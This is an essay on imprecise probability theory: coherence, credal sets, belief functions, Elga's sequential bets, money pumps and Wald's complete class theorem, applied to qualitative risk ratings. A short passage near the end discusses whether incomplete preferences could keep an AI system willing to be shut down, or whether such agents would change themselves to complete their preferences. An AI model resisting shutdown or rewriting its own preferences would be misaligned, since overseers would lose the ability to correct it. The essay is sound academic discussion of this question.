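When a person has priced every gamble, coherence amounts to three rules. The buying price L(f) is at least the worst payoff of f. Multiplying the stakes by a positive number multiplies the price by the same number. Finally, L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g), so the price for two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate prices. A cautious buyer may pay more for the pair because the two gambles can partly insure each other. With de Finetti's single prices, the last rule is an equality.

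Both tests assume that you would accept together any deals you would accept one at a time. Hájek questions this assumption, which one-price arguments also depend on. Someone who is short of a bus fare might place little value on either of two small prizes but a lot on both, if together they would cover the fare. Walley's theory avoids such cases by measuring payoffs in units whose value to the person doesn't depend on how many they already have. Money is a fair approximation only when the stakes are small compared with the person's wealth.

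### Natural extension and the lower envelope theorem

A person's prices for a few gambles indirectly set bounds on the prices of many others. Natural extension finds those bounds. It gives the highest buying price that the existing prices and coherence alone imply for a new gamble.

Jack is still willing to pay €5,000 for the first prize and €4,000 for the second. A third prize is worth €2,000 for green, €3,000 for red and €4,000 for black. Miranda calculates that he should pay at least €2,800 for it. At that price he would net −€800, +€200 or +€1,200, respectively. A one-fifth share of the second prize, bought at his existing price, would net −€800, +€200 or +€1,000. He already accepts that share, and the new deal is at least as good for every colour, so he should accept it too.

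We can reach the same figure from a credal set. Let M be the set of all probability functions that give each priced gamble f an expected value of at least L(f). The prices avoid sure loss exactly when M isn't empty. By the lower envelope theorem, they are coherent exactly when, for every priced gamble f, L(f) is the smallest expected value that any member of M gives f. The natural extension to a new gamble g is the smallest expected value of g over M.

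By the theorem, any closed, convex credal set generates coherent prices, and any coherent prices come from a credal set. So someone who starts with only buying and selling prices, and keeps them coherent, will behave as if they had a set of probabilities.

Natural extension adds no assumptions. Suppose two safeguards each have at least a 90% chance of working. De Cooman's formulas give at least an 80% chance that both work and at least a 90% chance that at least one works, so the chance that both fail could be as high as 10%. An analyst who put that chance at 1% would be adding the assumption that the failures are independent.

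Natural extension partly explains how Anthropic's four weaker claims could support its stronger one, that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". Suppose such misalignment would require all four claims to be false, and each claim has an upper probability of being false. Without a judgment about how the claims are related, natural extension implies only that the probability of such misalignment is at most the smallest of those four upper probabilities. Moving from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" requires a further judgment, such as that the claims are partly independent.

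### A worked example

Suppose an assessor thinks about the next year of a service and divides the possibilities into a minor incident, a major incident and no incident, exactly one of which will happen. The assessor gives these ranges:

- minor incident: 0.5 to 0.6
- major incident: 0.1 to 0.2
- no incident: 0.1 to 0.6

The ranges avoid sure loss, because some probabilities fit all three, such as 0.55, 0.15 and 0.3. But the ranges aren't coherent. The three probabilities must add up to 1, so "no incident" can be at most 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and at least 1 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.2. Natural extension tightens the last range to between 0.2 and 0.4 and leaves the other two unchanged.

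The prices show why the assessor has to accept this. Buying a $1 ticket on a minor incident for 50 cents and another on a major incident for 10 cents costs 60 cents in total and pays $1 if either incident occurs. This has the same result in every case as selling a $1 "no incident" ticket for 40 cents. The assessor was therefore already willing to make a trade identical to selling that ticket for 40 cents, despite refusing to sell it for less than 60.

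The credal set has four extreme points. For illustration, suppose a minor incident costs $1 million and a major one $20 million.

| Minor | Major | None | Expected cost | Chance that an incident is major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | $2.5 million | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | $4.5 million | 29% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | $2.6 million | 14% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | $4.6 million | 25% |

The expected cost lies between $2.5 million and $4.6 million. An insurer who held these opinions and had enough money to treat the sums as small would be committed to covering the loss for any premium above $4.6 million.

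A small change to the ranges produces a sure loss. If the assessor had put "no incident" between 0.5 and 0.6, the three lower bounds would add up to 1.1. An opponent could then sell the assessor all three tickets for $1.10, and exactly one would pay $1. If the assessor had instead put it between 0.05 and 0.1, the upper bounds would add up to 0.9. The opponent could then buy all three tickets for 90 cents and collect $1. Ranges on a complete list of exclusive outcomes avoid a sure loss exactly when the lower bounds add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds add up to at least 1.

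### What a list of intervals leaves out

Suppose the assessor adds that a minor incident is at least three times as likely as a major one. This removes the second row of the table, where the ratio is only 2.5. The first and last rows remain, and between them they contain the highest and lowest probability of every outcome. The new judgment therefore shrinks the credal set without changing any of the published intervals.

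If we know only that an incident has happened, the extra judgment still narrows the range for the chance that it is major, from 14–29% to 14–25%. The assessor will also now accept, without being paid, a gamble that wins $1 after a minor incident and loses $3 after a major one. Before, they would have demanded up to 10 cents to take it.

The loss can be much larger. Halpern describes two bags, each with 100 red, blue and yellow marbles. All we know is that the first has at most 50 blue and at most 50 yellow marbles, and that the second has as many blue marbles as yellow. Each event's lower probability is the same for both bags, and so is its upper probability. But if we draw a marble and learn that it isn't red, the lower probability of blue is 0 for the first bag and 1/2 for the second.

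Exact probabilities of events determine the expected value of every gamble, but bounds on those probabilities don't always determine a person's buying and selling prices for a gamble, so Walley's theory begins with gambles rather than events. An organisation that publishes only a range for each risk may have made useful comparisons between the risks that readers can't recover from the ranges.

### Belief functions

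Belief functions, from the theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, are a special class of lower probability. Instead of prices, we start with a total mass of 1 and divide it among sets of outcomes, according to how much of the evidence points to each set and no more precisely than that. Write m(B) for the mass on the set B, which is never negative, and is zero for the empty set. Then the belief in an event A, and its plausibility, are:

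Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over all B contained in A

Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over all B that overlap A

The belief in A is the total mass of the evidence that guarantees A, and the plausibility of A is the total mass of the evidence that doesn't rule it out. The coherent ranges in the incident example happen to have this form, with masses of 0.5 on "minor", 0.1 on "major", 0.2 on "none", 0.1 on "minor or none" and 0.1 on "major or none". The belief in "none" is then 0.2, and its plausibility is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4.

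An equivalent definition doesn't mention masses. A belief function gives 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain one, and for any number of events it satisfies

Bel(A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ) ≥ Σ Bel(Aᵢ) − Σ Bel(Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ) + … ± Bel(A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ)

where the sums run over single events, then pairs, then triples, with alternating signs. For probabilities this is an equation, the usual rule for not counting overlaps twice.

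Every belief function is the lower probability of some credal set, but Halpern shows that the converse fails. One counterexample uses four states, a, b, c and d, and two probability functions. One function gives each state 1/4, and the other gives a and c 1/2 each. "a or b" and "b or c" both have a lower probability of 1/2, and b alone has a lower probability of 0. A belief function with these values would have to give "a, b or c" at least 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 = 1. That event's lower probability is only 3/4, so no division of mass could produce these bounds, even though they are coherent.

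Belief functions also can't express the judgment that minor incidents are at least three times as likely as major ones, because that judgment doesn't change the probability bounds of any event. Walley's main criticism is of Dempster's rule, which combines two bodies of evidence by multiplying their masses and rescaling the result to remove contradictions. According to Miranda, Walley thought the rule reasonable only with extra assumptions about how the two bodies of evidence are related.

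### Does the gap reflect belief or bargaining?

De Finetti read Smith's paper and wasn't persuaded. In 1962 he and Savage conceded that no real person would accept every bet the one-price argument requires. But they thought a gap between someone's buying and selling prices shows only that the person hasn't finished thinking about the bet or that we haven't asked them enough questions. Vicig and Seidenfeld quote their analogy that a triangle has an exact area even if we know only its longest and shortest sides and so can only put bounds on the area.

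Like the comparison with heights, the analogy assumes that there is an exact value to find, which is the point in dispute. Levi distinguished imprecise probabilities, where an exact value exists or the person is committed to finding one, from indeterminate probabilities, where neither is true. We can't tell from prices alone which kind a person has. Miranda notes that we can always interpret a coherent set of prices as incomplete knowledge of one correct probability function. De Finetti and Savage may also have been less hostile to imprecision than they sound. Zappia argues in *De Finetti and Savage on the normative relevance of imprecise reasoning* that they sometimes accepted an interval of initial probabilities as a legitimate guide for decisions.

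They also tried to show that having two prices costs money. In their example, a vendor offers 100 tickets on an event A at prices of €1, €2 and so on up to €100, and another 100 tickets against A at the same prices. Each winning ticket pays €100. Someone whose probability for A is exactly 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on A and the 37 cheapest against it, and gains €3,581 if A happens and €981 if it doesn't. Someone with a range from 0.53 to 0.73 supposedly buys only 53 tickets on A and 27 against it, and gains €3,491 or €891, which is €90 less in each case.

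Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that the second person would be wrong to stop there. The missing tickets are ten on A and ten against it. Together they cost €910 and are certain to pay €1,000, so anyone with coherent prices should want the bundle, even if they have no view about any single ticket. Wheeler makes the general point that people who aren't obliged to trade aren't thereby obliged to abstain. The example does show that a buying price and a selling price for each ticket aren't a complete guide to choosing among many tickets. It is a separate question whether people can avoid such losses when offers arrive one after another.

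Another objection is that gaps between buying and selling prices come from bargaining. A bookmaker who is sure that a coin is fair might still buy at 48 cents and sell at 52 to make a profit. A forum post, *Imprecise Probability I*, interprets the gap as a measure of "adversariality", roughly how much the other side is working against you.

Ordinary haggling isn't much of a problem for the theory, because L(f) is the most you would pay, not your opening offer. An opponent who may know something you don't is a harder case. A stranger's keenness to sell you a ticket on a major incident is evidence that the incident won't happen, and keenness to buy one is evidence that it will. You might therefore quote 10 cents to buy and 20 cents to sell, even if your credence before anyone approached you was exactly 15%. Hájek mentions correlations between a bet and the event it is about as one of several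 reasons prices and credences can differ.

So a gap doesn't prove that someone lacks an exact credence, but it doesn't come only from self-interest either. Seamus Bradley's (2019) chapter *Imprecise Probabilities*, in a book on validating computer simulations, cites evidence that real bid–ask spreads can also respond to uncertainty about how an asset will perform. We could try to separate the causes by asking someone to price bets on a coin toss and on the incident, at the same stakes and against an opponent who plainly knows nothing about either. A profit margin or a dislike of risk should widen both gaps, so any extra width on the incident would be harder to attribute to those causes.

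The objection is also a problem for advocates of hidden numbers, who need prices to reveal credences. If bargaining and suspicion can make a person's buying and selling prices differ, they can also distort a single price that an opponent forces the person to name.

### What prices require of a rating in words

An assessor who accepts the betting framework takes on commitments by using words like "unlikely". Suppose a scale defines "unlikely" as a probability below 30%, and a report rates each of three outcomes "unlikely" when one of them must happen. The upper bounds add up to only 90%, so the assessor faces a sure loss, even though the report contains no estimates. To be coherent, the assessor must also accept implied bounds that they never wrote down, such as the 0.4 ceiling on "no incident".

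The framework requires little beyond that. Someone who gives every uncertain event a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 passes both tests, because they never pay for a ticket that might lose. Miranda lists among the theory's open problems that coherence may be too weak to produce informative conclusions. An advocate of numbers can fairly complain that a vacuous rating is useless, but it isn't irrational by the standards of the betting argument.

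The argument yields an exact probability only for an assessor who would buy and sell a bet at the same price. If someone has rated a catastrophe "low", we may learn their upper bound by asking for the lowest premium at which they would sell insurance against it. They can then refuse to bet on the catastrophe at anything close to that price without breaking any rule set by Smith, Williams or Walley.

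## Whether choices reveal a single probability

An assessor can decline every bet on a catastrophe, but a company offered a safeguard has to buy it or go without. The decision form of the implicit-numbers argument is that this choice measures the probability the company assigns to the catastrophe. Suppose a company pays $1 million for a safeguard that prevents a loss of $1 billion. At a probability of 0.001, the expected loss is $1 million, so the payment suggests that the company puts the probability at 0.001 or higher. If it had refused, we would infer 0.001 or lower.

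Even this modest inference assumes that the safeguard eliminates the risk. If it only halves the risk, the payment implies a probability of at least 0.002. The inference also assumes that the company has no other reason to pay, such as pleasing a regulator, and that it considers a $1 billion loss exactly a thousand times as bad as a $1 million one. We can infer even less from a decision to release an AI model, because usually nobody has stated the cost of waiting or the size of the possible loss.

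The inference also assumes that the company has an exact probability. If it has a range, the payment is evidence about one end of it, and which end depends on how the company decides. A company that acts on the worst case will pay if its upper probability is at least 0.001. A company that changes its current practice only when every probability in its range favours the change will pay only if its lower probability is at least 0.001.

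Choices reveal a single probability only if the company has a definite preference at every price. An advocate of hidden numbers will reply that more choices give a better measurement, and they often do. If the company would pay $4 million for the safeguard but not $8 million, the probability is between 0.004 and 0.008. Asking whether it would pay $6 million halves that interval, and further questions can narrow it more. But if the company has no view about whether the safeguard is worth $6 million, asking about that price doesn't narrow the interval.

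### The completeness axiom

Savage's 1954 theory has a completeness axiom, which states that for any two acts a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Savage defined one event as more likely than another, for a given person, if that person would rather have a prize depend on it. So anyone with complete preferences between acts also has a complete ranking of events by likelihood, including the comparisons with coin tosses that most assessors couldn't make.

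Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that having to choose something is a bad argument for the completeness axiom. Someone who has to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might just pick one. If adding a dollar to the egg wouldn't settle the choice, they aren't indifferent. They have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and picking the egg doesn't show that they preferred it.

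Gaps can show up when someone makes the same choice repeatedly. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, considers a ticket that pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on a distant New Year's Day. You would gladly pay 1 cent for it and would refuse to pay 99 cents. At around 50 cents you might decide on a whim. You might buy at both 50 and 51 cents at ten o'clock, then refuse both prices five minutes later. Anyone who saw only the first pair of choices would conclude that your credence was at least 51%. But a person with an exact credence who got distracted could behave the same way, so unstable choices don't prove that someone's credence is a range.

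The economist Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as an ideal. His *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann 1962) drops this axiom for choices between lotteries with known probabilities. One of its theorems was false as stated, and a correction with the same title (Aumann 1964) gave extra conditions under which it holds. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok 2001) showed that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences of this kind. The person prefers one lottery to another when every function in the set ranks the first higher.

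In these theories the gaps come from people's values, since the probabilities are known. This complicates matters for both sides, because a company might be quite sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.4% and still have no idea how much to spend to prevent one. Its choices would then have gaps even though its credence was exact.

Truman Bewley's 1986 discussion paper, *Knightian Decision Theory*, located the gaps in people's beliefs instead. Bewley dropped completeness from a version of Savage's theory and kept most of the other axioms. He proved that a person whose preferences satisfy the remaining axioms has one utility function and a set of probability functions, and prefers one act to another exactly when it has higher expected utility under every probability function in the set. If we picture this credal set as a committee, as we did earlier, the person prefers one act to another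 only when every member does.

Bewley added an assumption he called inertia, which says that people keep to the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000) explains that without it, people with gaps in their preferences could make a series of decisions inconsistent with each other.

Suppose a company's range for the probability of the $1 billion catastrophe is 0.0005 to 0.005. On every probability in the range, a safeguard is worth having if it costs less than $500,000 and not worth having if it costs more than $5 million. At $1 million, the answer depends on which probability is used. Because of inertia, the company won't buy the safeguard if it doesn't have it, and won't remove it to save $1 million if it does. An analyst who calculates break-even probabilities will infer a probability below 0.001 from the first choice and above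 0.001 from the second, even though the company's range was the same both times.

Real companies also stick with what they have out of habit or fear of blame, so this pattern isn't good evidence that they follow Bewley's rule. But it shows how choices can mislead someone who assumes they reflect a single probability.

Completeness alone doesn't guarantee a single probability either. People who follow Γ-maximin choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest, and can compare any two options. With the same range, a Γ-maximin company would pay up to $5 million for the safeguard, as if the probability were 0.005. A bystander with the same range and rule, but nothing at stake, would pay at most 5 cents for a ticket worth $100 if the catastrophe happened, as if the probability were 0.0005. To exclude this, Savage needed a further axiom, namely that a choice between two acts shouldn't depend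 on the outcome in cases where both acts have the same outcome.

### Elga's two bets

Bewley and Aumann showed that a consistent theory can describe people with incomplete preferences, but having such preferences could still be a bad idea. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that it is irrational to have a range of probabilities instead of an exact one, because there is no good rule for acting on a range.

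In Elga's example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Let H be the claim that the next object will be toothpaste. It seems natural to have no exact credence in H, and Elga supposes that yours is a range from 10% to 80%. Someone then offers you two bets, one straight after the other. On Bet A, you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false. On Bet B, you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false. You know in advance that both offers are coming, you learn nothing about H in between, and you care only about money and value each dollar equally.

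| Bets accepted | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | −$10 | +$15 | −$5 to +$12.50 |
| B only | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If your credence in H is exactly p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive when p is below 60%. Bet B is worth 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive when p is above 40%. Every probability is below 60% or above 40%, so with an exact credence you will accept at least one bet. But if your credence is a range of 10–80%, each bet is worth taking at some probabilities in the range and worth refusing at others. You seem free to refuse A and then B, which would leave you with nothing when accepting both would have earned you $5 for certain.

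The problem comes from the order of the offers, since anyone with coherent prices would accept the two bets as a bundle.

Elga thinks a perfectly rational person would not refuse both bets, and challenges defenders of ranges to find a rule that forbids it. One possible rule is to use the midpoint of the range, 45%. A ticket worth $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to you. It would be strange for your evidence to determine an exact price when it can't determine an exact credence. Under another possible rule, refusing bet A narrows your range to 60–80%, so you then want bet B. Elga objects that you would be changing your mind about H without new evidence, like someone who becomes confident of rain because they have put on a poncho.

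### Looking ahead and keeping to a plan

Several philosophers replied that Elga had overlooked what people can work out in advance. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that someone who follows Γ-maximin, and knows that they will go on following it, never refuses both bets. Mahtani goes through the steps for a range of 10–80%:

1. If you have accepted A, accepting B guarantees $5. Refusing it leaves you with A alone, whose lowest expected value is −$5. So you would accept B.
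2. If you have refused A, accepting B has a lowest expected value of −$7.50, while refusing it leaves you with nothing lost or gained. So you would refuse B.
3. When you decide about A, you are therefore really choosing between both bets, worth $5, and neither, worth $0. So you accept A, and then B.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that his argument does not rule out Γ-maximin. He added that the rule has a drawback, since following it sometimes means paying to avoid learning relevant information.

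Chandler shows that a person who looks ahead can still refuse both bets under the more permissive rules, E-admissibility and maximality. E-admissibility allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the set, and maximality allows any option that no single alternative beats under all of them. According to a forum *Summary* of Andreas Mogensen's paper *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen considers this a fault in maximality but still prefers the rule to Γ-maximin, which he finds too restrictive.

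Mahtani objects more generally that looking ahead works only if you can predict what you will do about bet B. But part of the reason for thinking that people have ranges was that they waver and decide on a whim, and whims are hard to predict. A person who always follows Γ-maximin doesn't waver. With a range of 10–80% for H, they would always be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a $1 ticket on H.

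I think this is a good objection to Γ-maximin as a description of people who can't make up their minds. The objection is weaker if the rule is meant as advice, because they could decide to follow it.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga relies on principles of rationality that are too strong, and that people with probability ranges can choose sensibly without following them. It helps their case that, as Chandler points out, nobody in Elga's story ever chooses between taking both bets and taking neither. By the time you decide about B, you have already accepted or refused A, which rules out one of those two outcomes, so the ordinary rule against picking an option when a better one is on offer doesn't apply. Anyone who gives this reply must accept that someone can know everything in advance, pass up a certain $5 and still have made no mistake.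 Elga finds that incredible, though he admits he has no further argument against it.

An agent could instead choose a whole plan at the start. Refusing both bets is a bad plan, because accepting both is better whether or not H is true. An agent who refuses A should do so as part of a plan to accept B, and then carry out that plan.

Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money and whose probability for rain is a wide range. In one situation she refuses bet A and is then offered bet B, and in the other she is offered only B. Refusing B has the same consequences for her in both, so Elga asks how it could be irrational in only one. If she doesn't mind breaking plans, Elga says, a rule against breaking them is about as plausible as a rule against breaking mirrors.

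Sally's case makes it hard to say that she is required to keep to her plan. But a defender of the imprecision reply only has to show that Sally can get the $5, or avoid missing it by mistake, without having an exact credence. She has no preference between accepting and refusing B, so she loses nothing by letting her plan decide.

Elga's conclusion would also give only limited support to the claim that qualitative judgments hide numbers. It concerns perfectly rational people, and he says that more than one exact credence may be reasonable on the same evidence. An assessor who wrote "low" and was then persuaded by Elga would have to choose a number, but that wouldn't show that they had one when they wrote the word.

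### Trading down

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person, that leaves them worse off by their own standards. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested one for people with incomplete preferences. They start with A and swap it for B, which they can't rank against A. They then swap B for A−, a slightly worse version of A that they can't rank against B either.

Let A be $40, A− be $39 and B be a ticket worth $100 if H is true. With Elga's range of 10–80% for H, the ticket's expected value is anywhere from $10 to $80, so you have no preference between it and either sum of money. You might then swap $40 for the ticket and the ticket for $39, losing a dollar even though you could see all the trades coming.

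Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends completeness with a money-pump argument. It also gives money-pump arguments for the other standard axioms of expected utility, but Thornley points out that those arguments assume completeness. So anyone who resists the argument for completeness can resist the others too.

Thornley resists it by noting that nothing forces you to make these trades. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each improvement, would keep paying for trades that bring them back to the option they started with. A person with gaps in their preferences is only permitted to make both trades, and can avoid the loss by never choosing an option they consider worse than one they turned down earlier. If you had given up $40 for the ticket, you would then refuse to sell it for $39.

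This policy never makes you act against your preferences, assuming that you know which choices are coming, can predict what you will do, and have transitive strict preferences. Suppose you turned down A and now have to choose between B and C, and the policy rules out B because B is worse than A. Choosing C would go against your preferences if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, so you would have known from the start that both later options were worse than A, and you would have taken A.

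The policy also deals with Elga's bets. If you refuse A, you give up the chance to take both bets for a certain $5. Refusing B as well would leave you with nothing, which is worse than $5, so the policy requires you to accept B. Elga would object, as he did in Sally's case, that the past shouldn't matter, but here too you use the policy only to choose between options that you don't rank.

Thornley is mainly interested in artificial agents, and hopes that gaps in an AI system's preferences could make it willing to be shut down. Some AI safety researchers had argued that a capable AI system would have to maximise expected utility to avoid losses like these. As part of that debate, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops a more precise policy called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent considers the plans it still finds acceptable and picks any that wasn't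 strictly worse than another of those plans at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that agents who plan ahead in this way never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when they are uncertain about what will happen. To simplify the proofs, he gives the agents exact probabilities, so his results cover gaps in values but don't directly cover a range of probabilities like Elga's.

A critic of Petersen's article objected that such an agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it still chose its direction arbitrarily. Petersen also shows that when the agent meets options it hadn't foreseen, the policy can settle some choices between unranked options but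 never all of them.

*Why Not Subagents?* goes further than the critic, arguing that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to commit or change themselves in ways that complete their preferences. Who is right matters a great deal for AI safety, because a proposal for making AI systems accept shutdown may depend on those preferences staying incomplete. It matters less for the claim that qualitative judgments hide numbers. If a company settles on a plan and afterwards acts as if it had an exact probability, that probability came from settling on the plan and wasn't already in an earlier judgment.

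### Wald's theorem

Money pumps and pairs of bets deal with a few choices at a time. In 1947 the statistician Abraham Wald proved a much more general result, the complete class theorem, which is the best argument for thinking that choices reveal probabilities. It concerns whole policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. In modern versions, a policy has the highest expected utility under some probability distribution over the states of the world if and only if it isn't strictly dominated, meaning that no other policy does better in every state.

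Elga's bets show why. We can plot each row of the table as a point, with the payoff if H is true on the horizontal axis and the payoff if H is false on the vertical axis. "A only" is at (−10, 15), "both" is at (5, 5), "B only" is at (15, −10) and "neither" is at (0, 0). If you can also choose between policies at random, say by tossing a coin, your options fill the shape that these points enclose. The undominated policies lie on its upper-right edge, which runs from "A only" through "both" to "B only". At any point on that edge, we can draw a line that touches the shape without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives a probability of H that would make that policy best. "Neither" is below the edge, so no probability makes it best.

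Someone who thinks qualitative risk judgments hide numbers can say that anyone with a sensible policy acts as if they had a single probability, even if they say they have only a range. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, notes that this is true even of people who follow Wald's minimax rule, which guards against the worst case without using probabilities.

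In its simple form, the theorem requires finitely many states. It also requires that people can randomise. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) illustrates this with two urns of 100 balls. The first has 49 white balls and 51 black ones, and the second has white and black balls in an unknown proportion. You can bet on white from the first urn, white from the second or black from the second, for the same prize. Someone who dislikes ambiguity might choose the first urn, with its 49% chance of winning. No probability makes that the best choice, because white and black from the second urn can't both have a chance below 50%. Yet neither of the other bets is better for every possible mixture in the second urn. Tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on from the second urn is better, because it gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the mixture. If you can't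 or won't randomise, none of your other options dominates the first urn.

Greinecker and Kuzmics then show that randomising isn't always necessary. We can restate their main example for a ticket that pays $1 if some event happens. Suppose your probability range for the event is 25–75%. If someone quotes you a price of 40 cents, you can decline both to buy and to sell. Now suppose you have to leave instructions before you know the price, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $1 and tells you nothing about the event. You could plan to buy below 25 cents, sell above 75 cents and otherwise do nothing, but you would do better to buy below 50 cents and sell above 50. The second plan adds a purchase a quarter of the time, at an average of 37.5 cents, and a sale a quarter of the time, at an average of 62.5 cents. The extra purchases and sales cancel out as bets on the event, so you gain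 an average of 6.25 cents over the first plan whether or not it happens.

In this example, the only undominated instructions have a single cut-off price, just as they would for someone with an exact credence. The same holds in the general model, where traders don't know how prices are related to values. Any undominated instructions there would be optimal under some exact probability distribution. The gap between buying and selling prices can therefore disappear when people set their policy in advance, which is a serious problem for anyone who expects to see ranges in people's behaviour.

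The theorem still can't show that everyone should have complete preferences. Thornley points out that it assumes them, since it starts with people who can already rank outcomes within each state. A company that can't say how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing $1 billion doesn't meet this condition. The theorem also applies to a policy chosen as a whole, so it applies less to people who make decisions one at a time.

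### Is the "as if" probability a belief?

Even if all the conditions hold and a company's policy is the best one under some probability, we might still ask whether the company believes that probability.

Three people with different beliefs might all accept both of Elga's bets. The first has an exact credence of 50%. The second has a range of 10–80%, looks ahead and follows Γ-maximin. The third chooses the same way but has no idea about H, so their range is 0–100%. Accepting both bets is the best policy for any probability from 40% to 60%, so we can say that all three act as if their credence were in that interval. This is true of the first person's beliefs but badly misdescribes those of the other two. According to Nehring (2016), the official purpose of a theorem that represents choices by probabilities is to redescribe behaviour compactly, and the theorem doesn't explain that behaviour.

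The example also shows that the probability needn't be unique. With only a few policies to choose from, a whole interval of probabilities will usually fit. A richer set of options can narrow the interval to a single probability, as when a trader chooses a cut-off of exactly 50 cents. But the theorem doesn't determine which cut-off to choose. Greinecker and Kuzmics show that, in models where people have a set of probabilities, the set always contains a suitable probability if it is closed and convex. So someone with a range of 25–75% who chooses a 50-cent cut-off acts on one of the probabilities they already thought possible, and can still consider all the others possible.

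We can infer a single probability from a choice only if we also know how bad the loss would be to the chooser. A company that will pay up to $1 million for a safeguard acts as if a $1 billion loss had a probability of 0.001, but also as if a $2 billion loss had a probability of 0.0005. For a global catastrophe, it is hard to see where a figure for the loss would come from.

Knowing a company's risk rating isn't enough to predict what probability its choices will imply. Suppose three companies rate the same $1 billion catastrophe "low", which they all use for probabilities below 1 in 1,000. Each decides in advance to buy any safeguard that costs less than a set limit. The first company's limit is $10,000, the second's is $200,000 and the third's is $900,000. All three limits fit the rating, but the first company acts as if the probability were 1 in 100,000 and the third as if it were 90 times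 higher.

Once a company has a policy, however, critics can do this arithmetic. They can ask the first company why it treats the risk as 1 in 100,000. The company can't reply that it only said "low", because its policy is much more specific than its rating. It has to defend the figure, dispute the value the critics put on the loss, or change the limit.

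## Whether weak evidence calls for a range, and how ranges learn

A company that treats a catastrophe as a 1-in-100,000 risk often has very little evidence for that figure. According to the normative claim in the imprecision reply, the company shouldn't have an exact credence in that case, because weak evidence calls for a range of probabilities. Some philosophers disagree, and another worry is that people with ranges are slow to learn from the evidence they do get.

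### The weight of evidence

Keynes noticed that new evidence can raise or lower a probability, but either way it adds to the amount of relevant evidence, which he called weight. Suppose you know that a coin is fair and have seen about half of its last hundred tosses land heads. You also have a mystery coin from a factory that makes coins of every possible bias. You might have a credence of 0.5 in heads for both, but you have far more evidence about the fair one. The philosopher James Joyce thinks a theory of belief should represent this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how credal sets can do so. Every member of your set gives the fair coin a 0.5 probability of heads, while the probabilities for the mystery coin range from 0 to 1.

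Joyce also argues that a credence of 0.5 in the mystery coin commits you to some surprisingly definite opinions. The usual way to reach 0.5 is to treat every bias as equally likely. In an example of his that Carr (2019) quotes in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, you would then have to think that a hundred tosses have a 17/101 chance of producing fewer than 17 heads. That is very slightly more than the 1/6 chance of rolling a one with a fair die, so you should prefer betting on the coin to betting on the die. It is hard to believe that you know so much about a coin you have never seen tossed.

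Treating all possibilities as equally likely can also give different answers to the same question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument of Chandler's that applies to the ice in clouds. Scientists can measure how long the ice stays up or how fast it falls, and one quantity is the inverse of the other. If the time is between 1 and 2 units, the rate is between 0.5 and 1. If all the times are equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the time is above 1.5 and the rate is therefore below 0.67. But rates below 0.67 make up only a third of the possible range, so treating all the rates as equally likely gives them a chance of one in three. A credal set that contains every distribution doesn't favour either description.

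People who prefer exact credences can represent the weight of evidence by a credence's resilience, meaning how little it changes in response to new evidence. If you treat every bias of the mystery coin as equally likely and then see it land heads three times, your credence in heads on the next toss rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Three heads from the fair coin leave your credence at 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that resilience captures this difference, but objects that it can't justify preferring a bet on the fair coin to the same bet on the mystery coin, because both bets have the same expected value. This objection matters only if the preference is reasonable, and many defenders of exact credences think it isn't.

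The width of a range isn't a reliable measure of the weight of evidence either. If two equally good witnesses tell you that a coin is biased, one towards heads and the other towards tails, you have more evidence than before but may still have a wide range. So when a risk assessor reports a wide range, we can't tell whether they have seen almost no evidence or a lot of conflicting evidence.

### Is a best guess arbitrary?

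A second argument for ranges is that any exact figure would be arbitrary, as the choice between 0.75 and 0.75001 for global warming suggested. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton thinks that anyone who finds it silly when a friend puts the chance of rain at 0.50496847 has already accepted that credences needn't be perfectly precise, so the only question left is how imprecise they should be in a given case.

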